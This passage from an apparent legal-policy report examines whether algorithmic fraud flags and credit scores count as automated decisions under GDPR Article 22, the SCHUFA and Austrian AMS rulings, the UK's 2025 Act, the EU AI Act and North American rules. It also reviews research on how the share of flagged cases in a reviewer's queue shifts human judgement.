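Another difficulty is whether "significant" refers to the effects a decision could have or only to those it did have. Suppose a system flags two claimants with the same score. A reviewer clears one within the hour and suspends the other's payments for two months. If possible effects count, the agency owes both claimants the safeguards, even though the flag barely affected the first. If only actual effects count, the agency cannot know at the time of the flag whether it owes the safeguards to either.

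An early automated step can rule out options that the human could otherwise have chosen. A recruiter who receives only the 20 highest-scoring applications out of 400 may read them carefully, but cannot hire any of the other 380 applicants. An underpaid claimant whom a model never selects for review is in a similar position to those 380.

The remaining complication is that focusing on the last step can distract from the earlier ones. A benefits office might train its reviewers well and audit their refusals, while nobody examines the threshold that determines which cases they see. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, thought this was perhaps the most significant of the five, because earlier automated decisions shape the options of whoever decides last.

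Binns and Veale expected that courts and regulators would struggle to find clear, fair and consistent interpretations across many realistic cases. Two years later, the CJEU had to rule on which stage counted as the decision in credit scoring, a common kind of multi-stage process.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. It compares each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave alike. It sends the resulting score to banks and other businesses, which decide whether to make a contract with that person.

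A woman the Court called OQ did not get a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked the company to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

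In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

The CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision, made before the bank acted on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. The processing was solely automated because SCHUFA's software produced the score without any involvement from the bank employee who acted later. The effect was significant because, according to the German court's findings, a bank refused the loan in almost every case where the score was too low.

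The Court was worried about a "lacuna in legal protection". If the score were treated as a preparatory act and only the bank's refusal as a decision, the restrictions in Article 22 would not apply to the scoring, although it largely settled the result. OQ would also have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could say that it took no automated decisions and so did not have to explain its logic, and the bank, which might have to explain, would generally not have the information. Lölfing and Boardman base the broader conclusion in their title, *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, on this part of the ruling.

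The resulting test is whether the third party "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to make, carry out or end a contract. That phrase may sound weaker than the German version, in which the contract must depend *maßgeblich*, roughly "decisively", on the score. German was the language of the case, and even the English text elsewhere refers to the score's "determining role". A score that is only one useful piece of information among many probably doesn't meet this test.

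SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends partly on how other companies use its scores. The same score could count as an automated decision at a bank that follows it almost without exception, but not at one that treats it as a minor factor. This makes compliance harder to plan, but otherwise a company could avoid the law by leaving the final step to somebody else.

The Court did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. The Wiesbaden court had to determine whether German legislation on scoring authorised the practice and contained the necessary safeguards.

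### The Austrian employment algorithm

Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied *SCHUFA* to a public body. The Public Employment Service (AMS) had developed a system called AMAS, better known as the AMS algorithm, to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. It used ten types of data, including age group, gender, health impairments, caring duties and a grouping by country. It placed each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects, and an adviser was supposed to discuss the result with them. The system did not consider motivation, addiction, debt or housing.

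A person's group affected the support they could receive. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people with low prospects could still use 90–95% of the support measures but not the expensive specialised training, while those in the middle group had access to everything.

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021 unless AMS found a suitable legal basis for it. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but nobody outside AMS could enforce those guidelines, and some advisers might simply adopt the score. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It reasoned that Article 22 covered only decisions taken without any human intervention, and that possible misuse by advisers was a separate matter.

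The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) set that judgment aside in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It held that the advisers' final say did not rule out an automated decision, since the bank had the final say in *SCHUFA* too. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court therefore had to establish what else the advisers took into account and how much weight they gave it. If the score was decisive, the employment service's own statute contained no provision authorising its use under Article 22.

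After rehearing the case, the lower court ruled for AMS again on 1 September 2025, this time because of how the process was designed. PPC Land reports that advisers always interviewed jobseekers before assessing them. Advisers could read an explanation of the classification, ask a colleague whether it was plausible, and change it. The software could not reverse their changes. AMS tracked these changes so that managers could intervene if an adviser routinely accepted the scores. The court concluded that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

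The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a system's recommendations. The court saw no indication that these advisers would do so despite the guidelines and controls. That is a fair conclusion about a well-designed procedure, but the safeguards the court listed mostly concern what advisers were supposed to do. Figures on how often advisers changed a score, and whether those changes were improvements, would be better evidence of whether the score was decisive.

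According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. The victory was of little practical use to AMS. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had already had to delete all the system's data and that the project was over.

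### What makes human involvement meaningful

EU regulators warned in their 2018 guidelines, well before the second AMS ruling, that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. A meaningful review needs someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

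The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took a similar position in its AI guidance, which predates the UK's 2025 change in the law. It said reviewers should weigh and interpret a system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and be able to go against it. The Dutch data protection authority paid more attention to working conditions in a document it opened for consultation in March 2025. It warned that human intervention must not be merely symbolic, and that time pressure or an unclear interface can affect a reviewer's judgement.

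Working conditions matter as well as formal authority. An agency can easily give every reviewer the power to reject the system's suggestion, but a reviewer with four minutes per file and a target to meet will seldom use it. Experiments can help to show how often reviewers depart from flags, but a court will usually have to rely on the agency's manuals, its case records and perhaps the evidence of a few employees.

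These requirements concern the review of a case that somebody has already selected. DWP's reviewers could meet nearly all of them when they refuse an advance. Because they do not see the model's score, they are arguably more independent than an Austrian adviser who sees one. But they also do not know about the flag, so they cannot question or correct it.

The flag itself would have meaningful human involvement only if someone considered whether the case deserved examination before the examination began. The Home Office says it now does something like this with its marriage tool, where staff manually review every case rated red. Such a check is useful only if the official knows why the tool selected the case and can send it back without an investigation. An agency that buys a flagging system to save staff time may not want to pay for a second human check.

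### Whether an ordinary flag qualifies

If EU law applied to the DWP advances model, either the refusal or the referral could count as the decision. The refusal looks like a human decision, because an employee who never sees the score can hardly draw strongly on it. The referral, however, follows from the score and the threshold every time, without anyone exercising judgement.

An advocate for the claimant would therefore argue that the referral is the decision and that it depends entirely on automated processing. The CJEU has already rejected the argument that a score falls outside Article 22 because it is only a "preparatory act". Part of its reasoning also applies fairly well to DWP. Like the bank in *SCHUFA*, the employee who refuses the advance could not explain the score, which in the employee's case is because they do not have it. The advocate could add that recital 71 would probably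 not mention fraud monitoring if Article 22 never applied to it, though the drafters may have been thinking of systems that block a payment outright.

DWP could reply that its model differs from the score in *SCHUFA*, where a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The earlier estimates suggest that staff approve most of the requests DWP's model flags. A referral that usually ends in payment does not decide whether the person gets the money. It leads to a check and, typically, a short delay.

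The Austrian court applied the ruling's test to an employment service that produced the scores and assigned the groups itself. This weakens another argument the department could make, that the ruling concerned three parties and a contract, whereas DWP both runs the model and takes the decision. A claimant does know whom to ask at DWP, so the gap that troubled the Court is narrower. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow the Austrian court, but it would be odd if an agency could escape Article 22 by doing its own scoring.

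A more practical objection is that a broad reading would cover a huge number of harmless systems. Tax offices, banks and customs services all use software to decide what to look at first. If each selection were an automated decision, many of these systems would need a specific law to stay in use. Supporters of a broad reading can reply that legislatures could pass such laws, and that a public debate about whom the state may single out for fraud checks would be welcome. That reply is persuasive for intrusive investigations, but much less so for routine choices such as the order in which a clerk opens the post.

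Article 22 is also a poor fit for flags, because one of its main safeguards is human intervention and a flag already brings in a human. A flagged person still lacks an explanation and a way to object to the selection. The clearest solely automated decisions in a system like DWP's are approvals made without anyone reading the request. These have legal effects, and the article's wording doesn't exclude favourable decisions, but few people will want to contest a payment they have just received.

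Whether a flag counts as an automated decision most plausibly depends on its consequences. If a flag automatically stops someone's benefit until a reviewer gets to the file, the person loses income because of a decision that no human took, and Article 22 probably applies. There is also a strong case that a flag is significant if it leads straight to a home visit or a long investigation. A flag that leads only to a short check of papers the agency already holds almost certainly falls outside Article 22.

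Repeated flags are harder to classify. Each check might be trivial, but a claimant who goes through six in two years because a model keeps giving the same score has a better argument that the system affects them significantly. It is unclear whether a court would consider the flags together. The CJEU did not have to address this in *SCHUFA*, where a single refusal was serious enough.

### What the agency must explain

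If a flag falls under Article 22, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because the agency's automated assessment rated her credit standing too low. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision.

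The organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, according to a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Giving the person a complicated formula does not satisfy this duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a flagged benefit claimant could be told that the claim would not have gone to a reviewer if the bank account had been more than three months old.

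The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025) also dealt with trade secrets, which Dun & Bradstreet had invoked much as SCHUFA did. An organisation that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise that could also work for fraud models, because an official outside the agency could examine the criteria without revealing them to potential fraudsters.

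In May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling and found that a credit agency had given a complainant too little information about its automated decision-making, as PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports. The person had filed the complaint in December 2018, more than six years earlier.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions that fall under Article 22, although its wording ("at least in those cases") could be read more broadly. A claimant may therefore have to prove that the flag had significant effects before getting the information that would help to prove it. National laws can also restrict these rights in order to protect crime prevention, taxation or social security. UK law, for instance, lets an agency withhold information when disclosing it would be likely to prejudice the detection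 of crime.

### The UK's 2025 Act

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR in its domestic law, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June 2025, replaced that article. The new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

Under the old rule, an organisation could take a significant decision solely by automated means only if one of the three exceptions applied. Now it generally may do so if it provides safeguards. It must give people information about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old approach remains mainly for decisions based on sensitive data. This could matter a lot for disability benefits, where a model would probably use health information.

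The legislation also defines "solely" for the first time. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and any assessment of this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, which includes a fraud score. A reviewer's approval would therefore be weak evidence of meaningful human involvement if the reviewer confirms nearly everything the model suggests. Ministers can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful human involvement and as a significant decision, so they could decide whether flags count as automated decisions.

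Without such regulations, a court would still have to choose whether the decision is the referral or the refusal, because the definition concerns human involvement "in the taking of the decision". UK judges may consider *SCHUFA* but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after the UK left the EU. If a judge treated a flag as a significant decision, the agency could usually keep flagging people, but unless an exemption applied, it would have to inform them and let them object.

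The Act somewhat reduces the incentive to add a token reviewer. Under the old rule, a human signature could turn a prohibited decision into a permitted one, but now the agency can often automate the decision openly if it provides the safeguards. That may be more honest, but it also makes it easier to remove reviewers who were doing useful work. The ICO added a notice to its older guidance, including the page *What if Article 22 doesn’t apply to our processing?*, saying it was under review because of the Act, so organisations should be careful about relying on it for the new rules.

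### The Commission's proposal

The EU may loosen its own version. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission presented a Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR and several other laws, according to the Austrian data protection authority's newsletter (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are permitted, instead of a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

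The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text before any of this becomes law, and they can change it. The contract provision would mainly benefit lenders, insurers and other businesses. A benefits or tax office would still normally need a law authorising its automated decisions. The Commission's wording also does not specify whether selecting someone for a check is a decision, so the argument over how *SCHUFA* applies to flags would continue.

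### Duties that apply without Article 22

A flagging system that falls outside Article 22 still has to comply with the rest of data protection law. The ICO advises that organisations need a lawful basis for their processing, including any new profiles they create, even if a human is involved in the decision. A risk score is personal data, so a claimant can in principle ask for a copy of it under the right of access. People can object to profiling by a public authority, though the authority can continue if it has compelling grounds. The exemptions for crime and tax may block either the request or the objection.

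The GDPR also requires an impact assessment for some systems that only assist human decisions. The requirement covers systematic and extensive evaluation of people "based on automated processing" if decisions with legal or similarly significant effects depend on it. Unlike Article 22, this wording does not include "solely", and the ICO's *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?* confirms that an assessment can be required even when Article 22 does not apply. An agency that uses a model to select benefit claims for fraud checks would struggle to argue that it needs no assessment. But the GDPR does not require the agency to publish the assessment, so a claimant might have to make a freedom of information request and could face the same redactions as the Public Law Project did.

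## How AI laws treat systems that only flag

Several AI laws start with a broader scope than Article 22 and also cover systems that help a human decide. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed. On the European Commission's current reading, a system that picks out benefit applications for fraud checks is high-risk under the Act, however carefully a reviewer examines each flagged application. That classification puts substantial duties on the agency and its supplier but gives the flagged person fairly little. Most of the duties start only in December 2027.

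### The Annex III list and its exemption

The Act bans a few uses of AI and reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III lists its intended use. The annex lists only specific uses within eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

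Article 6(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must do one of four things: carry out a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or perform "a preparatory task to an assessment". A flag comes before the reviewer's assessment, so a supplier would naturally claim the last of these.

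The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed under its own name, decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The national regulator that enforces the Act (the market surveillance authority) can later overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the Act's requirements.

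The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. Scoring people for fraud is profiling, so it hardly matters whether a typical fraud model's task counts as preparatory. But profiling alone does not put a system on the list. A tax office could profile millions of people with a model that is not high-risk, because Annex III does not mention ordinary tax checks.

### The draft guidelines of May 2026

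The Act required the European Commission to provide guidelines on these rules, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May.

The Commission does not seem to have adopted a final version of the guidelines by late November. It must consult the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, again before adopting one. Uuk's summary of the Board's 18 November meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) does not mention the guidelines. Even the final text will not be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively (Lewis Silkin, *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems*, 2026). Regulators and buyers will probably still follow it until a court disagrees.

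Under the draft, high-risk classification depends on whether a system's intended purpose appears in Annex III, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. The reviewer's role can help to show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to sign off the result. Under Article 22, by contrast, meaningful human review can take a decision outside the rule. The AI Act's approach makes sense because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and it would be odd if complying with that requirement meant that a system was no longer high-risk.

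The exemption is narrow under the draft. Software performs a narrow procedural task if it files visa documents into fixed folders or detects exact duplicates. One kind of flag also qualifies: marking incomplete forms so that staff can return them to the applicant. Software that scores or ranks cases, or labels documents as more or less useful, does not qualify, because it makes a value judgement that affects the reviewer's work.

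Under the AI Act's exemption, a preparatory task must have very little effect on the assessment that follows. The Commission's examples include indexing files and giving an official the relevant legal provisions. A task is no longer preparatory once the system evaluates the particular case. This is much narrower than the meaning in administrative law, where even the complaint in *Standard Oil* was only a preliminary step. A court could therefore find a flag too preliminary to review even if the flag is too influential to qualify for the exemption.

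Some flags involve no profiling. The European Commission gives the example of a customs tool that assesses the risk of a consignment from its route, description and payment method, and so evaluates goods instead of a person. A benefits office could convincingly say the same of a model that looks for contradictions in application forms if the model were used only to prompt applicants to correct them. If the model treated contradictions as a sign of dishonesty, it would be evaluating the applicant's reliability, which the Commission includes among the personal aspects that profiling can cover.

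A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into parts. For example, an agency might buy one module that compares addresses, another that estimates the probability of fraud and a third that distributes the files. If their combined output materially influences individual decisions, the Commission treats them as a single system, even if one module would be exempt on its own. Functions that are genuinely separable can stay exempt.

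The most relevant example is a system that analyses applications for benefits such as sickness pay, looks for irregularities or signs of fraud, and flags some for investigation. A human then assesses whether each flagged claim is fraudulent. The Commission classes this system as high-risk because flagging determines which applications face "further scrutiny, delay, suspension or potential refusal". It also classes as high-risk a system that helps decide which healthcare applications need an in-depth examination by an outside body, even if an official decides whether to forward each one. Systems that assess applications for income support and rank them by priority are high-risk as well, because a low rank can delay a payment.

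The Commission's reading of point 5(a) seems stronger than the objections to it, though a court could still reject it. A supplier could object that the point does not mention fraud or flags, and that estimating the chance of fraud is different from evaluating eligibility. The Commission gives this objection some support elsewhere in the draft, where it says fraud-detection systems should not be high-risk "in general". But it bases that remark on recital 58, which concerns only systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services. Point 5(a) also lacks the express exclusion for fraud detection that point 5(b), on credit scoring, contains.

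An EU agency with a model like DWP's would probably be covered. A Universal Credit advance is an early payment of a benefit, and the model estimates fraud, not the ability to repay. The agency might still argue that a repayable advance is a kind of loan, so the fraud exclusion for credit scoring should apply. But the draft lists repayable advances among public financial services only for schemes where the authority may first assess creditworthiness.

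### Flags outside the high-risk class

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page also gives examples of systems outside the high-risk class, including a tool that only recommends which office or employee should assess a benefit application. This classification is reasonable if the tool allocates cases by postcode or language, but much less so if it can send a case to a fraud team, because that amounts to flagging it. An agency that relied on this example would need to show that the choice of reviewer did not affect how closely anyone examined the claim.

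Many private systems that flag cases also fall outside the high-risk categories. The draft describes an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf and not for the police, so its system is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading. A bank's anti-money-laundering tool is also outside the credit-scoring category, unless the bank intends to use it to assess creditworthiness too. Yet a flag from such a tool can lead a bank to block an account, and the law often forbids the bank from telling the customer that it has reported them.

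Annex III covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for health insurance, but the Commission thinks this wording does not include AI that checks whether a claim is valid. A person would therefore have more protection when a public office flags their claim for sickness benefit than when a private insurer flags their claim for treatment, even if they wait equally long for the money.

The draft gives tax and customs authorities similar leeway for administrative checks. It excludes these checks from the law enforcement category and does not count tax relief as a public benefit, but a system that also detects criminal offences can still be high-risk.

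The Act also applies only to AI, and its preamble excludes software that follows rules written entirely by people. DUO's risk profile for student grants appears to have been a points system of this kind. If so, none of the Act's high-risk duties would apply to a similar profile today, even though the Dutch government compensated students for the original.

### Duties that would reach a flag

If a flagging system is high-risk, both its provider and its deployer (the organisation that uses it) have duties. An agency that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

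The system must automatically log events as it runs, and the deployer must generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The logs could preserve evidence of a flag that the case file does not mention. But they are mainly meant to help the provider, the deployer and regulators monitor the system, and the Act does not entitle a claimant to a copy. Six months is also rather short, since an appeal can easily take longer to reach a hearing.

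The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They need to understand the system's output, be aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated cue even against other evidence) and be able to disregard the output. An agency that hides scores from its reviewers, as DWP does, would have to give this job to somebody else, such as a team that looks at referrals as a whole and can stop them. The Act's requirement rests on the assumption that such people will catch errors, which experiments can test.

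Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must identify who is likely to be affected, how they might be harmed and how they can complain. For a flagging system, that ought to include delays and repeated checks on honest people, which an agency could easily overlook if it considered only wrongful refusals. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, which agencies will have to use once it is final. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It would be useful to add a specific question about people whom the system flags and the reviewer clears.

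Deployers must also tell people if a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, which may help flagged people more directly. This duty applies even without a refusal, so it also covers people whom the reviewer clears. However, a general notice on the application form might well be enough to meet it. A claimant could then learn that a model scores every application but not that it had flagged theirs.

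### An explanation for someone who was cleared

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that these effects harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated.

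Suppose a model flags a woman's application for housing benefit. The agency holds the application for six weeks while a reviewer checks her bank statements, then approves it in full. The approval has legal effects, but they are in her favour. To use Article 86, she would have to show that the agency made another decision about her that was harmful.

Her case would be strongest if she already received the benefit and an official suspended it because of the flag. Suspension is a decision, and six weeks without housing support is a significant effect even if the money eventually arrives. If she had instead made a new application that waited in a queue, the agency would say it had decided nothing until it approved the application. She could reply that the referral was itself a decision, much as the CJEU treated the score in *SCHUFA*. It is uncertain whether a court would agree. If the delay were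 one day, as is typical for DWP's advances, she would almost certainly fail to show a significant effect.

Someone whom the reviewer refuses has a stronger claim to an explanation, though the agency could argue that the refusal was based on the reviewer's findings and not on the model's output. The Commission's draft guidelines weaken this argument by describing flagging as "instrumental" to decisions about benefits. In the earlier worked example, Article 86 would probably cover most of the 897 refusals, but most of the 2,673 honest people whom the reviewers cleared would get no explanation.

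Article 86 also gives people a right only to an explanation, not to have a flag withdrawn. EU or national law can restrict that right, which agencies may find useful in fraud cases. A cleared claimant might do better with Article 85, which lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, even without an adverse decision. But the authority would check whether the system complies with the Act, and the claimant might never learn why the model selected her.

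### When the duties start

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before those duties were due to start. Annex III systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updates.

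If a public authority's system is on the market or in use before the December 2027 date, and nobody significantly changes its design afterwards, the provider and the authority have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An agency that introduced a flagging model in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties applied. It is unclear whether regularly retraining a fraud model on new cases would count as a significant change. Private companies with older systems have no deadline unless they significantly change the design.

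It is less clear when Article 86 applies. White & Case note that the postponement is limited to Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that make a system high-risk are in Chapter III, so an agency can plausibly argue that nobody can rely on the right to an explanation until those rules apply too.

### Triggers in Canada and the United States

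Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers systems that only flag cases. It applies to systems that fully or partly automate an administrative decision, including those that make a related assessment of a client. Government guidance says this includes tools that sort cases by risk or identify them for human review. Before using a system, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that determines the level of safeguards required.

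Canada's immigration department has published such an assessment for a model that sorts visitor visa applications. The model can approve the eligibility of the most straightforward applicants, while officers assess the rest. The Directive applies even though this model flags people who need less scrutiny, not more. But the duty to explain individual decisions mainly covers refusals and regulatory action. An applicant whom a model selects and an officer then approves can expect little more than a general notice that the department uses automation.

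In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal.

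Whether M-25-21 covers a flag depends on which decision or action one looks at. The score may be the only basis for opening an investigation, but the agency can say that the reviewer's findings are the principal basis for a refusal. A flag that suspends payments would probably be high-impact, but one that leads to a short check of existing records might not be. The memorandum also does not directly bind the states that are buying software to check food-stamp applications, and people generally can't sue to enforce it.

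Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. That Act covered AI that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The narrower replacement, SB 26-189, was adopted in May 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027 to automated technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and healthcare. The technology need not make the decision alone, so the law could cover a score that affects how a human treats an application. It is less clear whether the law covers a score that only sends the application to a human for review. The new law gives people rights to correct data and obtain human review only after an adverse outcome, so these rights would not help an applicant who was flagged and then accepted.

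California's privacy regulations are the least likely of these laws to cover a system that only flags cases. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, credit and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, and government agencies are exempt. The regulations do not apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A lender whose staff properly examine every flagged application would therefore not be covered, although the same review would not change a system's class under the EU's AI Act.

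The California rules can still apply to people a system leaves out, because no human may have considered them. For example, an employer's software might reject low-scoring job applications before a recruiter sees them. California's separate employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, also cover systems that only facilitate a human decision. A rejected applicant could use those rules to challenge a discriminatory ranking even if a recruiter had read every application.

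## How a pre-selected caseload changes a reviewer's judgement

How well a reviewer judges a case depends partly on the other cases they see. This matters because most of the laws described so far treat the reviewer as a safeguard. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, fraud made up 17% of the 3,570 that the model flagged but 0.4% of the rest. Someone who works only on the flagged queue sees fraud about 40 times as often as a colleague who handles the rest. This can change how each of them reads a file, even if neither sees the model's scores.

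### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists usually study this with signal detection theory, which separates two things that a simple error rate combines. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well a person can tell problem cases from clean ones. The decision criterion is how much evidence the person needs before calling a case a problem. Two equally sensitive reviewers can make very different mistakes if one needs strong evidence and the other needs little.

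In the standard version of the theory, the evidence in each file adds up to a single number. The numbers for honest claims form a bell curve centred on 0, and those for fraudulent claims form a curve of the same width centred on *d′*, which is measured in standard deviations. The curves overlap, so every criterion produces some errors. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the criterion that produces the fewest is

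criterion = *d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) ÷ *d′*,

where *p* is the share of fraud the reviewer expects and ln is the natural logarithm. At 50% the second term is zero and the criterion lies midway between the two curves. It rises as fraud becomes rarer, because a suspicious-looking file is then more likely to be an odd but honest one.

The table applies this formula to the 3,570 flagged claims, assuming a *d′* of 2. The reviewer's skill and the files are the same in each row, and only the expectation changes.

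| Share of fraud the reviewer expects | Frauds refused, out of 600 | Honest claims refused, out of 2,970 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 | 1 |
| 17% | 348 | 107 |
| 50% | 505 | 471 |

A reviewer who knows that 17% of the claims in the queue are fraudulent is right to refuse claims more readily than one who reads a random mix. But a reviewer who overestimates that share and assumes half are fraudulent refuses more than four times as many honest people as one who expects 17%. The real figures could be worse, because the honest claims in the queue were selected for resembling fraud and are probably harder to distinguish from it.

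Even if the reviewer's expectation is accurate, two claimants could submit identical files and get different answers because only one file arrived in the flagged queue. The reviewer has in effect counted the selection as evidence. If the model picked a claim because of a new bank account, and the reviewer then finds the new account suspicious, the same fact has counted against the claimant twice.

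### Missing what is rare

Experiments on visual search suggest that people move their criterion in roughly this way. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Airport screeners show a similar pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later study by Wolfe and colleagues, in which newly trained screeners searched X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at finding them in that set, and the improvement carried over into the fifth, when threats were rare again. A reviewer's recent caseload may therefore affect judgement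 for a while after the mix of cases changes.

The best evidence from ordinary working conditions comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 100 mammograms into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they were added slowly enough to keep the overall share of cancers at about 1%. Six of the 14 radiologists in the study later read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where the share was 50%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant.

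The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory readings would not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have made them more careful in the clinic, which would have reduced the difference between the settings. The argument is persuasive, though the radiologists were also free from the interruptions of a normal working day during the laboratory session.

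*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each was between a condition in which 1–30% of the displays contained a target and one in which 40–60% did. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence to say "yes", but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The average shift in the evidence they needed was 1.8 standard deviations, and professionals shifted about as much as novices. The less precise studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign that journals favoured striking results, so the true effect may be smaller.

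In the identity-checking experiments in *You shall not pass*, people made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer, whether face and document matched or not. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* describes the same pattern in forensic comparisons, where examiners miss more matches when matches are rare and declare more false ones when matches are common. By analogy, reviewers of flagged claims are likely to miss less fraud and refuse more honest people than they would with a random mix of claims, while staff who handle unflagged claims are likely to miss more fraud and refuse fewer honest people.

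### Concepts that widen

Another group of experiments found almost the opposite. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Neither a warning that blue dots would become rarer nor a $10 bonus for the most consistent participants removed the effect.

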